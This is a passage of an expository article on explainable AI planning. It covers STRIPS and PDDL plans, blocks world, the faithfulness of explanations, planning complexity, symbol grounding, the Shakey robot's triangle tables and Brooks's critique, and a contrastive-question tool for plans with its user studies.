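# Symbolic plans and graphs as explanations of what an agent does, and why they rarely scale or combine with learned perception

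## What a symbolic plan records, and what a neural network does not

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called a planner, works out a sequence of actions in advance. The planner starts from a symbolic description of the world, made up of named facts such as "block A has nothing on it" that are each either true or false. Because the facts and actions have names, a person can read the finished plan, ask why a step is there and check the answer. An artificial neural network instead turns input numbers into output numbers through layers of weighted sums, using weights set by a training procedure. Anyone with access can inspect every number, but the numbers aren't labeled with what they represent.

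Neural networks are good at perception and symbolic plans are easy to inspect, so researchers have long tried to combine them in one agent. These attempts tend to work poorly when the problem gets large or when the facts have to come from a camera instead of a person.

### A plan for three blocks

The usual teaching example is blocks world, in which a robot arm stacks blocks on a table into towers. The arm moves one block at a time and can only lift a block that has nothing on top of it. Slaney and Thiébaux, in *Blocks World*, concede that the problem has little direct practical significance, but it has been the most common example in planning research since the 1960s.

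*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) gives an example with a table and three blocks, A, B and C. A *state* is the set of facts that are true at one moment, and by convention any fact missing from the set is false. The starting state has five facts: C is on A, A is on the table, B is on the table, B is clear (nothing is on it), and C is clear. The *goal* is a list of facts that must be true at the end, in this case that A is on B and B is on C. Each *action* has *preconditions*, the facts it requires, and *effects*, the facts it makes true or false. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal.

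| Action | Needs | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Move C from A to the table | C is clear; C is on A | C is on the table; A is clear | C is on A |
| 2. Move B from the table onto C | B is clear; C is clear; B is on the table | B is on C | B is on the table; C is clear |
| 3. Move A from the table onto B | A is clear; B is clear; A is on the table | A is on B | A is on the table; B is clear |

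The goal does not require C to be on the table, but the plan moves it there because that makes "A is clear" true. Move 3 needs that fact to put A on B, which is part of the goal. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) describes this kind of chain, from an action through later preconditions to the goal, as one of the best-known answers to "why is this action in the plan?". The preconditions and effects in the table also explain the order. Move 1 needs "C is clear", which move 2 makes false, so move 1 has to come before move 2. Likewise, move 2 needs "B is clear", which move 3 makes false, so move 2 has to come before move 3.

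A *plan trace* is a record like this table, which lists the actions in order with the facts each one required and changed. The term also covers records of the search that found the plan.

Planners today mostly read their problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which grew out of the notation of STRIPS, the 1971 planner of the robot Shakey. In PDDL the second and third moves are two uses of one general action:

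```
(:action stack-from-table
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (clear ?x) (clear ?y)
                     (on ?x table) (not (= ?x ?y)))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?y)
               (not (on ?x table)) (not (clear ?y))))
```

A person wrote those lines, and the planner uses them exactly as they stand.

A network trained on camera images could learn to make the same three moves. Its complete record of the decision would be a very long list of multiplications and additions, with no entry labelled "A is clear". An onlooker could still say that the network moved C to free A. That would fit the network's behaviour, but it would not show that the network used that reason. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) makes this point with a thermostat, which behaves as if it followed the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees" but contains no such rule. A planner does contain its rules,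 in a form that both the program and a reader can use.

### Graphs as explanations

A graph in the mathematical sense is a set of nodes joined by edges. A good deal of work on explaining agents consists of drawing such graphs, but the nodes and edges can mean quite different things in different graphs.

In a *causal graph*, an arrow runs from a cause to what it affects, as in the chain from "move C" to "A is clear" to "move A" to "A is on B". A *policy graph* describes an agent's habits. A policy is the rule, often a neural network, by which an agent picks an action in each state. Each node of the graph groups similar states, and each arrow shows an action the agent takes there and where it leads. For a block-stacking agent, one node might hold every arrangement in which something sits on A, with an arrow labelled "unstack" to the node where A is clear.

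A *search graph* shows the alternatives a planner tried. The starting arrangement above allows three moves: C to the table, C onto B, or B onto C. The search graph can contain all three and whatever followed from them, while the plan includes only the first of the three. Chakraborti and colleagues classify displays of the search as debugging tools for people who build planners. A user who wants to know why the robot moved C learns more from the causal chain.

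### Explanations that decide and explanations that describe

Some graphs directly determine the agent's actions, while others come from a second model fitted to the agent afterwards. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which reviews more than 250 papers on agents that learn from reward, calls the first kind of explanation intrinsic and the second post-hoc. It lists five works in which a graph is the policy itself and nine in which a graph imitates an opaque policy.

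Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the original model everywhere, it would be the same model, and the original would be unnecessary. Her example is a program that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Suppose the program uses only age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the data she discusses, so a second model could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race. That rule would be a false explanation because the program does not use race.

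The property missing there is *faithfulness*. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's output. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They also argue that built-in explanations need testing too. Researchers had treated attention, the weights by which a language network combines parts of its input, as readable by design, but later experiments cast doubt on that. Because an explanation almost always leaves something out, Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness measured by degree.

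There is no settled way to measure faithfulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Rudin's race rule would do well on that test with ordinary prisoners' files, but would fail if someone changed the race in a file and left age and record alone. So the result depends on which inputs the tester picks. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that this difficulty is general. They prove that common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite order when the explanations single out parts of the input. For example, a film review may contain both "superb" and "delightful", either of which is enough for a program to label it positive. An explanation that names only "superb" passes a test that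 keeps that word and deletes the rest, but fails one that deletes that word and keeps the rest.

This is easier with symbolic plans, with two reservations. The chain from move 1 to the goal shows why the plan works, but not why the search produced this plan rather than another that might have worked. The trace is also only as reliable as its initial facts. If a camera program wrongly reports that B is clear, the trace faithfully records a mistaken decision.

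### Why size matters

Three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways: six with all three in one tower, six with a stack of two beside a single block, and one with each block directly on the table. Helmert's (2025) lecture course at the University of Basel, *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, gives 501 arrangements for five blocks and 58,941,091 for ten. Eighteen blocks have more than 588 quadrillion.

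The symbolic description grows much more slowly than the number of possible arrangements. In Bylander's encoding, *b* blocks need *b*² + *b* facts and *b*³ − *b*² actions, so ten blocks take 110 facts and 900 actions. This compactness is a large part of why symbols are useful. But the planner still has to find a route through the arrangements, and a short description can cover an enormous number of them.

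Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan exists is *PSPACE-complete*. This means that a computer can solve the problem using an amount of memory that grows as a polynomial in the problem's size, and that the problem is as hard as any other that can be solved within such memory. No known method solves every case in polynomial time.

The first half of the proof shows that a program can check whether a plan exists without writing the plan down. With *n* facts there are at most 2ⁿ states, so even the shortest plan may be far too long to write down. The program instead picks a halfway state, checks whether each half of the plan is possible, and keeps splitting the halves. It reuses the same memory for each check but takes longer to run. For the second half, Bylander used facts to record the contents of a computer's memory and actions to carry out its steps, so that a plan exists exactly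 when the computation ends in acceptance. This works even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects, so planning is hard even when every action is very simple.

The exact difficulty of planning is unknown even when each action has only one precondition and one effect. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*. For problems with only six facts, they needed about two weeks on one processor core to establish that no shortest plan exceeds 39 actions.

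These results concern worst-case problems, and many problems that people actually write are much easier. In blocks world, one can always put every block on the table and then build the goal towers from the bottom up, which takes time proportional to the number of blocks. Slaney and Thiébaux subtitled their 1995 report on the subject "Ten Thousand Blocks in Under a Second". But finding the *shortest* plan is NP-complete, so again no fast general method is known, and their program for it handles up to about 150 blocks.

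Other problems can be solved with a good estimate of the distance to the goal. A popular estimate counts the moves that would still be needed if actions never made anything false. In the three-block problem, it gives 2 after moving C to the table but 3 after either of the other opening moves, so choosing the lowest estimate gives the right first move. Hoffmann (2011), in *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, analysed an ideal version of this estimate in 30 standard test domains. In 24 of them, it detects every dead end (a state from which the goal cannot be reached). In 12, the search method of FF, a planner he helped to develop, would finish in polynomial time using the ideal estimate. That estimate is NP-hard to compute, so real planners approximate it, though Hoffmann reports that in many domains the approximation keeps most of these advantages.

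Even when planning is fast, a plan or policy graph can be too large for a reader to take in, so a person or an algorithm has to decide what to leave out. Rudin cites psychologists' estimate that a person can hold roughly seven items in mind at once. A plan for a thousand blocks can have over a thousand moves, and a policy graph with a node for every arrangement of ten blocks would have nearly 59 million nodes.

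### From pictures to facts

So far, somebody has told the planner which facts hold, but a robot's camera supplies pixels. The dominant way to process them is *end-to-end learning*, which trains one network to turn raw input into final output with no hand-written step in between. The training method, gradient descent, calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the error, then shifts the weight in the direction that lowers it.

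Now put a true-or-false symbol in the middle. Suppose the network gives "A is clear" a score of 0.30, the program counts a fact as true above 0.50, and A really is clear. A small change to a weight lifts the score to 0.31. The fact is still false, the robot makes the same wrong move, and the error has not changed at all. Write *z* for the score, *y* for the resulting symbol (1 or 0), *w* for the weight and *E* for the error. The chain rule gives

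d*E*/d*w* = d*E*/d*y* × d*y*/d*z* × d*z*/d*w*.

The middle term is zero everywhere except at 0.50, where *y* jumps and has no slope. The product is therefore zero, and the weight gets no correction however badly the robot is doing.

Passing the raw score along would restore the slope, but a precondition needs a yes or a no, not a score like 0.30. Engineers can also train the recogniser separately on labelled pictures, in which case people decide what "clear" means in each picture. Latplan, a system that learns its own symbols from images, uses one of the existing methods for training through discrete symbols.

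Even a symbol that trains well may not mean what its name suggests. If we rename "clear" to "g17" throughout the block problem, the planner produces the same plan, because the reader supplies the meaning of the name. Harnad called this the *symbol grounding problem* and compared it to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more unknown characters. Defenders of symbolic AI replied that the symbols only need to be connected to the world in the right way. Harnad thought this badly underestimated the task, since understanding "horse" is mostly a matter of being able to pick out the horses in a stream of images.

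*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad's target was symbolic AI alone and that his proposed remedy was a hybrid. Networks would learn the features that distinguish members of a category from everything else, and the elementary symbols would name those categories. He also ruled out a self-contained symbolic module, and a planner that takes its input from a recognition network plainly has one.

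Engineers face a narrower problem, in which the system must tell from sensor data whether a given symbol is true. In *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, Mättas, Järv and Tammet warn that work on language models also uses "grounding" to mean looking things up or citing documents, which does not by itself tie a word to what it denotes. They reserve "neurosymbolic" for systems in which explicit symbols with defined operations are used directly in learning or inference.

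### Three questions for any such system

If a person wrote every fact and action that a symbolic plan uses, the names are as trustworthy as that person, but someone must repeat the work for each new task. If a neural network found the symbols instead, someone must work out what they mean.

A graph that chooses an agent's actions may look identical to one fitted to an agent that has already been built. Only tests against the agent's behaviour or internal workings can show how faithfully the fitted graph explains what the agent does.

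As the problem grows, the search may become too slow, the explanation too long to read, or the list of symbols too long for anyone to write.

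## Shakey, 1971: a robot whose plans could be read

A team at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in Menlo Park, California, worked on Shakey, a mobile robot, from 1966 to 1972. Shakey was a rack of electronics on wheels with a television camera and a rangefinder on top. It had no arm, but it could drive between rooms and push boxes. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), a collection of extracts from the project's technical reports, describes two complete systems, one from 1969 and a far more advanced one from 1971. The 1971 system used the same vehicle but had a new computer and new software, including the planner STRIPS.

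### Five levels and 170 facts

Raphael, Duda and colleagues (1971), in *Research and Applications*, their final report to NASA, divide the 1971 system into five levels:

1. The vehicle and its radio links to the computer.
2. Low-level actions, such as ROLL and TILT, which operate the motors and the camera.
3. Intermediate-level actions, such as going through a door or pushing a box, which combine low-level ones.
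4. STRIPS, which arranges intermediate-level actions into a plan.
5. PLANEX, the executive, which starts each action in the plan and checks the result.

The third level could already cope with small failures. Each of its actions is a table that pairs conditions with responses. The program scans down the table, carries out the response for the first condition that holds, and then usually starts again from the test for whether the job is finished. By default it gives up when the same row comes up a fourth time.

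All the levels share one model of the world, a list of statements in predicate logic. INROOM(BOX2, RCLK) means that a box is in a room, and UNBLOCKED(DMYSCLK, RMYS) means that one side of a door is clear. Other statements give coordinates in feet and their likely error. The model for the 1971 experiments began with 170 statements, which was a lot for a problem-solving program at the time. The team chose the predicates and wrote the preconditions and effects of each action by hand. An experimenter could add facts by typing them at a teletype.

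### Blocking a door with BOX2

The first task in the NASA report is "USE BOX 2 TO BLOCK DOOR DPDPCLK FROM ROOM RCLK". RCLK is a room with a clock on the wall, and the door connects it to RPDP, the room with the PDP-10 computer. Shakey starts in RUNI, the Unimate room. Its only way out is through RMYS, the "mystery room", the one room whose contents the model lists as unknown.

A language program turns the sentence into the goal BLOCKED(DPDPCLK, RCLK, BOX2), and STRIPS tries to prove that goal from the facts in the model. If the proof fails, STRIPS looks for an action whose effects would let it continue, then tries to prove that action's preconditions (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*). BLOCK would achieve the goal here, but it requires the robot to be in the clock room, so STRIPS looks for an action that gets the robot there. It works backward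 in this way until it finds an action whose preconditions already hold, then works out the state that would follow and resumes the proof from there. Several actions may look useful at any point, so the process is a tree search.

| Step | Plan for this task | Generalised plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GOTO2(DUNIMYS) | GOTO2(PAR6) |
| 2 | GOTHRUDR(DUNIMYS, RUNI, RMYS) | GOTHRUDR(PAR6, PAR7, PAR5) |
| 3 | GOTO2(DMYSCLK) | GOTO2(PAR4) |
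| 4 | GOTHRUDR(DMYSCLK, RMYS, RCLK) | GOTHRUDR(PAR4, PAR5, PAR2) |
| 5 | BLOCK(DPDPCLK, RCLK, BOX2) | BLOCK(PAR1, PAR2, PAR3) |

GOTO2 drives to a door and GOTHRUDR drives through it. In the right-hand column, parameters replace the names of the doors, the rooms and the box, so the same plan can serve other tasks.

The program by Fikes and colleagues replaces each occurrence of a name in a plan with its own parameter. It then repeats the proofs of the preconditions and makes two parameters equal only where a proof needs them to be. In their example, a robot goes from room 1 into room 2 and pushes a box back into room 1. The same two actions would work if the box ended up in a third room, but using one parameter for both occurrences of room 1 would force the first and last rooms to be the same.

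### The triangle table

STRIPS saves the generalised plan in a format that the team called a triangle table. Each step has a row for the facts it needs and a column for the facts it makes true. A fact is repeated down its column until a later step deletes it, and an asterisk marks it in every row where a step relies on it. An extra column on the left holds the facts that must be true before the plan begins. These are the marked facts for the blocking plan, in words:

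| Step | Needed from the start | Supplied by an earlier step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Go to the first door | The robot is in the first room; the door joins the first and second rooms and is clear on the near side | |
| 2. Go through it | The same, and the door is clear on the far side | The robot is next to the first door (step 1) |
| 3. Go to the second door | The door joins the second and third rooms and is clear on the near side | The robot is in the second room (step 2) |
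| 4. Go through it | The same, and the door is clear on the far side | The robot is in the second room (step 2) and next to the second door (step 3) |
| 5. Block the target door | The box is in the third room and can be pushed; the target door belongs to that room and is clear on that side | The robot is in the third room (step 4) |

Unmarked facts are side effects that no later step depends on. For example, after step 2 the robot is also next to the first door. To see why the robot drove to the second door, a reader can look down the column for step 3 and find the asterisk in the row for step 4.

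Fikes and colleagues designed the table for the executive, PLANEX, not for a human reader. This makes it a better explanation, because a person reads the same table that PLANEX acts on. But the table omits the path of the box, since BLOCK is a single step and the pushing routine works out the path. In this task the robot has to push BOX2 around BOX1 in two legs, and the plan doesn't mention BOX1.

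### A box in the way

PLANEX first fills in the parameters that the goal fixes: the target door, the clock room and BOX2. It leaves the other two rooms and the doors along the route unspecified. It then checks the table backwards from the goal. If the goal is already true, it stops. Otherwise it tests whether step 5 alone could achieve the goal, then steps 4 and 5, and so on. It runs the first step of the shortest of these sequences that would work.

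To test steps 3 to 5, PLANEX takes the marked facts in those three rows, except any that the three steps will supply themselves. The team called this set a *kernel*. PLANEX repeats the check after every action, so it can skip a step that has become unnecessary by chance or repeat one that failed. If no kernel is true, STRIPS has to plan again.

In the experiment, someone puts a box in the mystery room, in front of the door to the clock room. A vision routine called CLEARPATH takes a picture and finds that the way is blocked. Another routine, OBLOC, measures the box, names it BOX3 and adds it to the model, along with the fact that it blocks the door. OBLOC also records, without any test, that the box can be pushed, an assumption that Raphael and colleagues admit may be optimistic.

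Steps 3 to 5 no longer work, because the only door between the mystery room and the clock room is blocked. But the whole plan works again with the mystery room as the first room and the PDP-10 room as the second. The robot goes through the PDP-10 room into the clock room, then blocks the door it has just used. PLANEX only needs new values for the open parameters, so STRIPS does not have to produce a new plan. According to the list of doors, a detour through the ramp room would also have worked, and the triangle table contains no reason to prefer one detour to the other.

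### What the team ran

Raphael and colleagues wrote this account before the experiments took place. They describe the experiments as "now being planned" and give the results they expect. The next year, Fikes and colleagues reported that the team had run and filmed an experiment in which a box blocked the door to the third room and the robot went around through a fourth room.

They do not give the number of attempts, the failures or the time the physical robot took, so its reliability is hard to judge. In *Shakey the robot*, a caption from his book on robots, Moravec (1998) writes that Shakey could carry out plans over a period of hours "on a very good day". In *Shakey* (2017), a retrospective by Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, Feigenbaum guesses that the robot travelled less than a kilometre in all its experiments combined.

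### Reusing plans

The second task in the NASA report is to move BOX3 away from the door. STRIPS can reuse the first four steps of the stored plan, which take the robot through one room into another, and add an UNBLOCK step. Two of the clock room's doors are now blocked, so the expected route goes through the ramp room.

Fikes and colleagues also measured how much stored plans help STRIPS by giving it five problems in a row, with and without access to the plans it had saved from earlier ones. The times are in minutes and seconds and include the time to generalise each new plan.

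| Problem | Time without stored plans | Search nodes | Time with stored plans | Search nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3:05 | 10 | 3:05 | 10 |
| 2 | 9:42 | 33 | 3:54 | 9 |
| 3 | 7:03 | 22 | 6:34 | 14 |
| 4 | 14:09 | 51 | 4:37 | 9 |
| 5 | No plan found | | 9:13 | 14 |

The plan for problem 5 has 11 steps. A separate series of eight problems led up to a 19-step plan for fetching three boxes from three rooms and pushing them together. The five timed problems suited the method well because each shares parts with earlier ones. The researchers also closed the doors to all the other rooms to keep the search from exploring them.

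Shakey's designers expected that a long stored plan could have so many preconditions that the theorem prover would be unlikely to prove them all, and that a growing collection of plans could overwhelm the planner. If an action repeatedly failed to produce one of its listed effects, the system had no way to correct the list.

Some planning researchers have recently gone back to these ideas. *Lifting* is the replacement of particular objects by variables. *Regression* works out what must be true before an action so that a goal is true after it. If an action *a* makes part of a goal *g* true and makes none of it false, then

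regr(*g*, *a*) = (*g* \ add(*a*)) ∪ pre(*a*).

Goal regression removes from the goal the facts that an action makes true and adds the facts it requires. Chen, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)*, give the example of a robot that must bring a cake to the kitchen. The last action is to put the cake down there, so regression gives the conditions that the robot is in the kitchen and is holding the cake. Lifting turns this into a rule for any object and any place. The kitchen also contains a dog, which the rule leaves out because the goal doesn't depend on it.

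Their planner, MOOSE, collects such rules from training problems and applies them to new ones. They report that it beats leading planners by large margins in domains where finding a plan is easy but finding the shortest one is hard. In a 2026 blog post named after the 1972 paper, which he calls an advert for his own work, Chen matches each rule to the part of a triangle table that starts at a given step. *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) applies regression and lifting to low-level demonstrations to learn high-level rules. MOOSE takes the action model and the starting facts as given, so it doesn't address how to get facts from a camera.

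### Painted boxes and plain walls

In 1966 the SRI team decided not to do extensive research on visual pattern recognition. They considered vision one of the most important problems in building such a robot, but they thought existing methods would be good enough for an environment that could still test their planning and control programs.

They also made that environment easy to see. According to the extracts in Nilsson's collection, the first system's objects were blocks and wedges painted plain red, grey or white. The team first used black for contrast, but the rangefinder needed reflected light, so they switched to red, which still looked dark to the camera. The floor tiles had no markings that the camera could detect. Pale walls and evenly spaced ceiling lights removed almost all shadows, and a dark strip marked the foot of each wall.

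The 1971 system never analysed a whole scene. Its actions called on six small vision routines, each with a narrow job such as checking whether a path was clear. Some of them used a program called LOBLOC, which worked out the exact position of an object from a rough one. LOBLOC points the camera at the expected spot, uses the model to calculate where the wall meets the floor in the picture, and erases everything above that line. It divides the rest into regions and picks as the floor the one with the lowest value of

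*D*² = (1 − *A*/*A*max)² + (1 − *R*/*R*max)² + (1 − *B*/*B*max)² + ((*Z* − *Z*min)/60)².

*A* is the area of the region, *R* is its squared perimeter divided by its area, *B* is its brightness and *Z* is the height of its lowest point. The formula favours a region that is large, bright, irregular in outline and low in the picture. This is reasonable for a pale, bare floor, but it would probably have failed on a dark rug. LOBLOC then looks for the faces of the box next to the floor and traces their lower edges to find the corners. At least two lower corners must be in view, and the robot's position must be known to within about a foot.

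The vision programs depended on the same model they were supposed to update. If the robot bumped into something in a room whose contents were listed as known, the bump routine corrected the robot's position instead of looking for a new object. The rerouting experiment worked in the mystery room partly because the model already allowed for unexpected objects there.

### Brooks's objection and the builders' reply

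Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought this sort of preparation undermined the whole approach. In *New Approaches to Robotics* (1991), he writes that Shakey worked only because its environment had been very carefully engineered. Twenty years later, no mobile robot working in a more general setting, such as an office, had matched everything Shakey did. Because the rooms were bare, there were few kinds of object to represent. The baseboards made it easy to find corners and correct the robot's position, and with so few boxes, one rarely hid another.

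More broadly, Brooks objected to how researchers had divided up the work. People who built planners assumed that computer vision would eventually supply a full description of the world, and vision researchers set out to produce one. Brooks argued that such a description was impossible to obtain and unnecessary for competent behaviour. Robots that sensed, modelled, planned and then acted were also slow, often taking one to five minutes or more for each cycle.

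His alternative, the *subsumption architecture*, connects sensors to motors through layers of simple behaviours. In his robot Allen, one layer used sonar to keep the robot away from people and obstacles, while another picked a distant place and steered the robot towards it. The parts exchanged small numbers whose meaning depended on the design of the sender and the receiver. This design let the robot react quickly but left no plan to read afterwards.

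Brooks also describes work by Rosenschein and Kaelbling, who argued that an observer can legitimately talk about a robot's beliefs and goals even if the robot manipulates no symbols while running. Their robot Flakey worked in ordinary SRI offices near Shakey's old rooms. They had compiled its program from a formal specification, so an observer could check claims about its beliefs and goals against that specification. For a robot without one, a description of its goals would be a post-hoc explanation that needed testing.

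The Shakey researchers were open about their simplifications. One of the extracts that Nilsson reprinted describes the initial environment as "real, but contrived" and the team's first step towards general vision as "very small indeed". Peter Hart does not mention Brooks in the 2017 retrospective, but he recalls that the team knew how limited the robot's sensors were and designed simple rooms to match. They had hoped to use existing vision methods, but found very few and had to develop their own. One result was the modern form of the Hough transform, a method for finding lines in images, which cars now use to detect lane markings.

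Hart puts more weight on execution. A planner that only prints its plan never has to deal with a blocked door. He credits the triangle tables and the third level's condition tables with making Shakey robust when things went wrong, but concedes that the robot's abilities fell short of the original aims. Nilsson adds that most modern planners still describe actions in the STRIPS style, although the STRIPS program itself is no longer used.

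Brooks and the builders agree about the rooms, and Brooks seems to be right about perception. The unexpected object in the experiment was a plain box in the one room where the model allowed for new objects, so we can infer little about how the system would have coped with a cluttered office. But Brooks's evidence is about how hard it was to get facts from a camera in 1991, and present-day robots that plan with symbols can get them using learned vision models. His evidence does not show that a symbolic plan is useless once the facts are available.

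## Asking a planner "why this and not that?"

Shakey's triangle table shows what each step of a plan depends on, but it doesn't show why the plan goes through the PDP-10 room instead of the ramp room. To answer that question, someone has to work out what the other route would have involved. Philosophers call the alternative in such a question the *foil*. A *contrastive explanation* compares what was done with the foil.

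People often leave the foil unstated. When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he replied, "That's where the money is." This explains why he robbed banks and not other places, but not why he robbed anything at all. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) retell the story in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* to show why an explanation needs a clear foil. Their program lets the user specify the foil, then has the planner make a plan that includes it.

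### From a question to a second plan

The program works with an existing planner and an existing PDDL model. It goes through five steps:

1. The user picks a type of question from a menu and fills in the actions.
2. The program turns the foil into a constraint and writes it into a copy of the model.
3. The planner solves the new problem.
4. A separate program, VAL, checks that the new plan is also valid in the original model.
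5. The screen shows the two plans side by side, with colours for actions that are new, missing or at a different time.

The user can then stop or ask another question, starting from the original model or from any modified one. If Π is the original model and φ is the constraint, Krarup and colleagues write the new model as Π × φ. Every plan for Π × φ must be a plan for Π that also satisfies φ, so a constraint can only rule out plans that the planner could have chosen before.

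The main example is a warehouse with six shelves in a ring. Two robots, Tom and Jerry, have to move pallet 1 from shelf 3 to shelf 6 and pallet 2 from shelf 6 to shelf 1. Only one robot fits at each shelf. A robot has to set up a shelf before either robot can unload a pallet there, and it can't set up a shelf while carrying a pallet.

In the original plan, Tom sets up the shelves and Jerry delivers both pallets. But Tom reaches shelf 6, where pallet 2 is waiting, after only three minutes, so a user might ask why Tom doesn't load it. The program invents a new fact, `has_done_load_pallet`, and adds it to the model in two places:

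```
New effect of load_pallet:
  (at end (has_done_load_pallet ?v ?p ?shelf))

New part of the goal:
  (has_done_load_pallet Tom p2 sh6)
```

The first addition makes the fact true whenever a robot `?v` finishes loading a pallet `?p` from a shelf. No other action makes it true, so any plan that reaches the new goal must include Tom loading pallet 2 at shelf 6.

| | Original plan | Plan in which Tom loads pallet 2 |
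|---|---|---|
| Tom | Sets up shelf 6 and shelf 1, then moves on to shelf 2 | Sets up shelf 6 and shelf 1, goes back to shelf 6 for pallet 2 and takes it to shelf 1 |
| Jerry | Takes pallet 1 to shelf 6, then pallet 2 to shelf 1 | Takes pallet 1 as far as shelf 5, waits 11 minutes, then takes it to shelf 6 |
| Total time | 20.003 minutes | 23.502 minutes |

The new plan takes three and a half minutes longer because Jerry has to wait while Tom uses shelf 6. The screen shows the actions and total times, but the user has to work out the reason from them.

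A user might then ask why Tom doesn't load pallet 2 on his first visit, instead of setting up the shelf. For this type of question, the program keeps the plan up to that point, inserts the loading action and has the planner continue from there. This time there is no plan, because both robots are carrying pallets, no shelf is ready, and neither robot can set one up.

The constraint forces an action into the plan, but it doesn't make the action useful. If the user asks why Tom doesn't set up shelf 4, the planner adds that step and leaves the rest of the plan much as before. The new plan takes 23.004 minutes, and nobody uses shelf 4. Krarup and colleagues tried a stricter constraint, in which the added action has to contribute to a goal through a chain of effects. The planner then had Tom put pallet 1 down on shelf 4 and immediately pick it up again, which satisfies the constraint but makes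 the plan take 29.003 minutes.

### What people ask about plans

The menu has seven types of question, which Krarup and colleagues derived from a study of 15 people with no background in planning. The participants watched animations of three plans: a family crossing a river, trucks and planes delivering six packages, and a robot arranging objects on a grid. They wrote 168 questions, of which 157 were "why" questions, six were "what" and five were "how". The seven types cover 151 of them.

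| Question | Number | How the program changes the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Why is action A in the plan? | 75 | The goal includes a fact that A makes false |
| Why A at this point and not B? | 35 | The earlier steps stay, B comes next, and the planner continues from there |
| Why is A not in the plan? | 17 | The goal includes a fact that only A makes true |
| Why does A come before B, and not after (or the reverse)? | 10 | New facts keep track of the order |
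| Why does A happen outside a certain period? | 6 | A requires a fact that is true only in that period |
| Why does A happen now, and not earlier (or later)? | 6 | A must happen, but only before (or after) a new time limit |
| Why does A not happen in a certain period? | 2 | A must happen in that period, but can also happen at other times |

The instructions for the second and third animations limited participants to questions about actions and decisions in the plan, which probably encouraged "why" questions. But participants could ask anything about the first animation, and 65 of their 67 questions were still "why" questions.

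The study gives weaker evidence that people have a particular alternative in mind. If a participant named no alternative, the researchers took the foil to be that the action did or didn't happen. The two question types that cover this case make up 92 of the 151 questions. The results may also depend on how much people can see. Krarup and colleagues cite a study in which people assessed a player of the computer game StarCraft, where much of the action is hidden. Over 70% of the questions in that study were "what" questions.

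### How long the answers take

Each answer requires another run of the planner, and planning is PSPACE-complete even without durations. To measure how long answers take, Krarup and colleagues took 12 problems from planning competitions and generated ten random questions of each type for each problem, 840 in total. The problems involved crew schedules on a space station, crates in depots, and elevators. The largest had 270 literals (basic facts in the problem description). The planner, POPF, had three minutes for each question, or six for each question about one difficult depot problem.

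In all 12 problems, the median question added less than four seconds to the time POPF needed to find a first plan, and in one it cut that time by about a minute. The effects of individual questions varied much more. In the difficult depot problem, which took POPF 245 seconds without any constraint, one question added 117 seconds and another cut almost the full 245.

But POPF failed to solve 86 of the 840 constrained problems in the time allowed, and the medians exclude these. The difficult depot problem accounts for 29 of the failures. Questions that required a plan without a particular action were also hard, with 30 failures out of 120, including all ten questions in each of two small crew-scheduling problems. The original plan for one of these problems had just 12 actions, so each action may have been necessary. The researchers had already replaced every question that was provably impossible,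 so in the 86 failed cases the user would learn only that time had run out.

This ambiguity is hard to remove because, once a problem includes numbers that actions can change, no program can decide in every case whether a plan exists. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, applies the same method of adding a constraint and planning again to systems that combine separate actions with continuous change, such as a moving car. If the planner finds no plan, he uses bounded reachability analysis, which can prove that none exists within a set limit.

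Some of the random questions led to better plans. In the difficult depot problem, one of them cut the plan's duration from about 256 to 171. The shorter plan was also valid in the original model, so the original plan was not the best one. If a user's suggestion leads to a longer plan, the suggestion may be bad, or the planner may have failed to find a good way to carry it out, and the comparison on the screen looks the same in both cases.

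Krarup and colleagues also tested longer conversations by adding up to 12 constraints, one after another, to each of 30 problems. POPF had five minutes for each attempt and solved 20 of the problems with all 12 constraints. Three became too hard by the fifth constraint. In most cases the number of constraints mattered less than whether any one of them was difficult.

### Whether the comparison helps

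In the second user study, 20 volunteers used the program to explore the warehouse plan. Ten had the full version, and ten had a reduced version that still showed each new plan beside the original but left out the colours and highlighted times. Participants then rated on a five-point scale whether the explanations were satisfying. The median rating was 4 ("somewhat agree") with the full version and 3 (neutral) with the reduced one. People with the full version asked an average of 5.1 questions, compared with 3.7 for the others.

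The researchers report a p-value of about 0.0000001 for the difference. Given their test statistic, that is too small for a comparison of 20 people, so they probably counted every answer to every item as a separate observation. More importantly, both groups could ask contrastive questions and see the resulting plans, so the study shows that people like having the differences pointed out, but not whether contrastive explanations are better than other explanations or none. It also measured satisfaction, not whether anyone understood the plan correctly.

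The participants' comments show the same gap as the warehouse example. One wanted to see "the logic behind the reason" for an action, and another wanted an argument for choosing one thing over another. Krarup and colleagues suggest using the causal chains in the two plans to generate such reasons, but their program doesn't do this yet.

### Correcting the person's model

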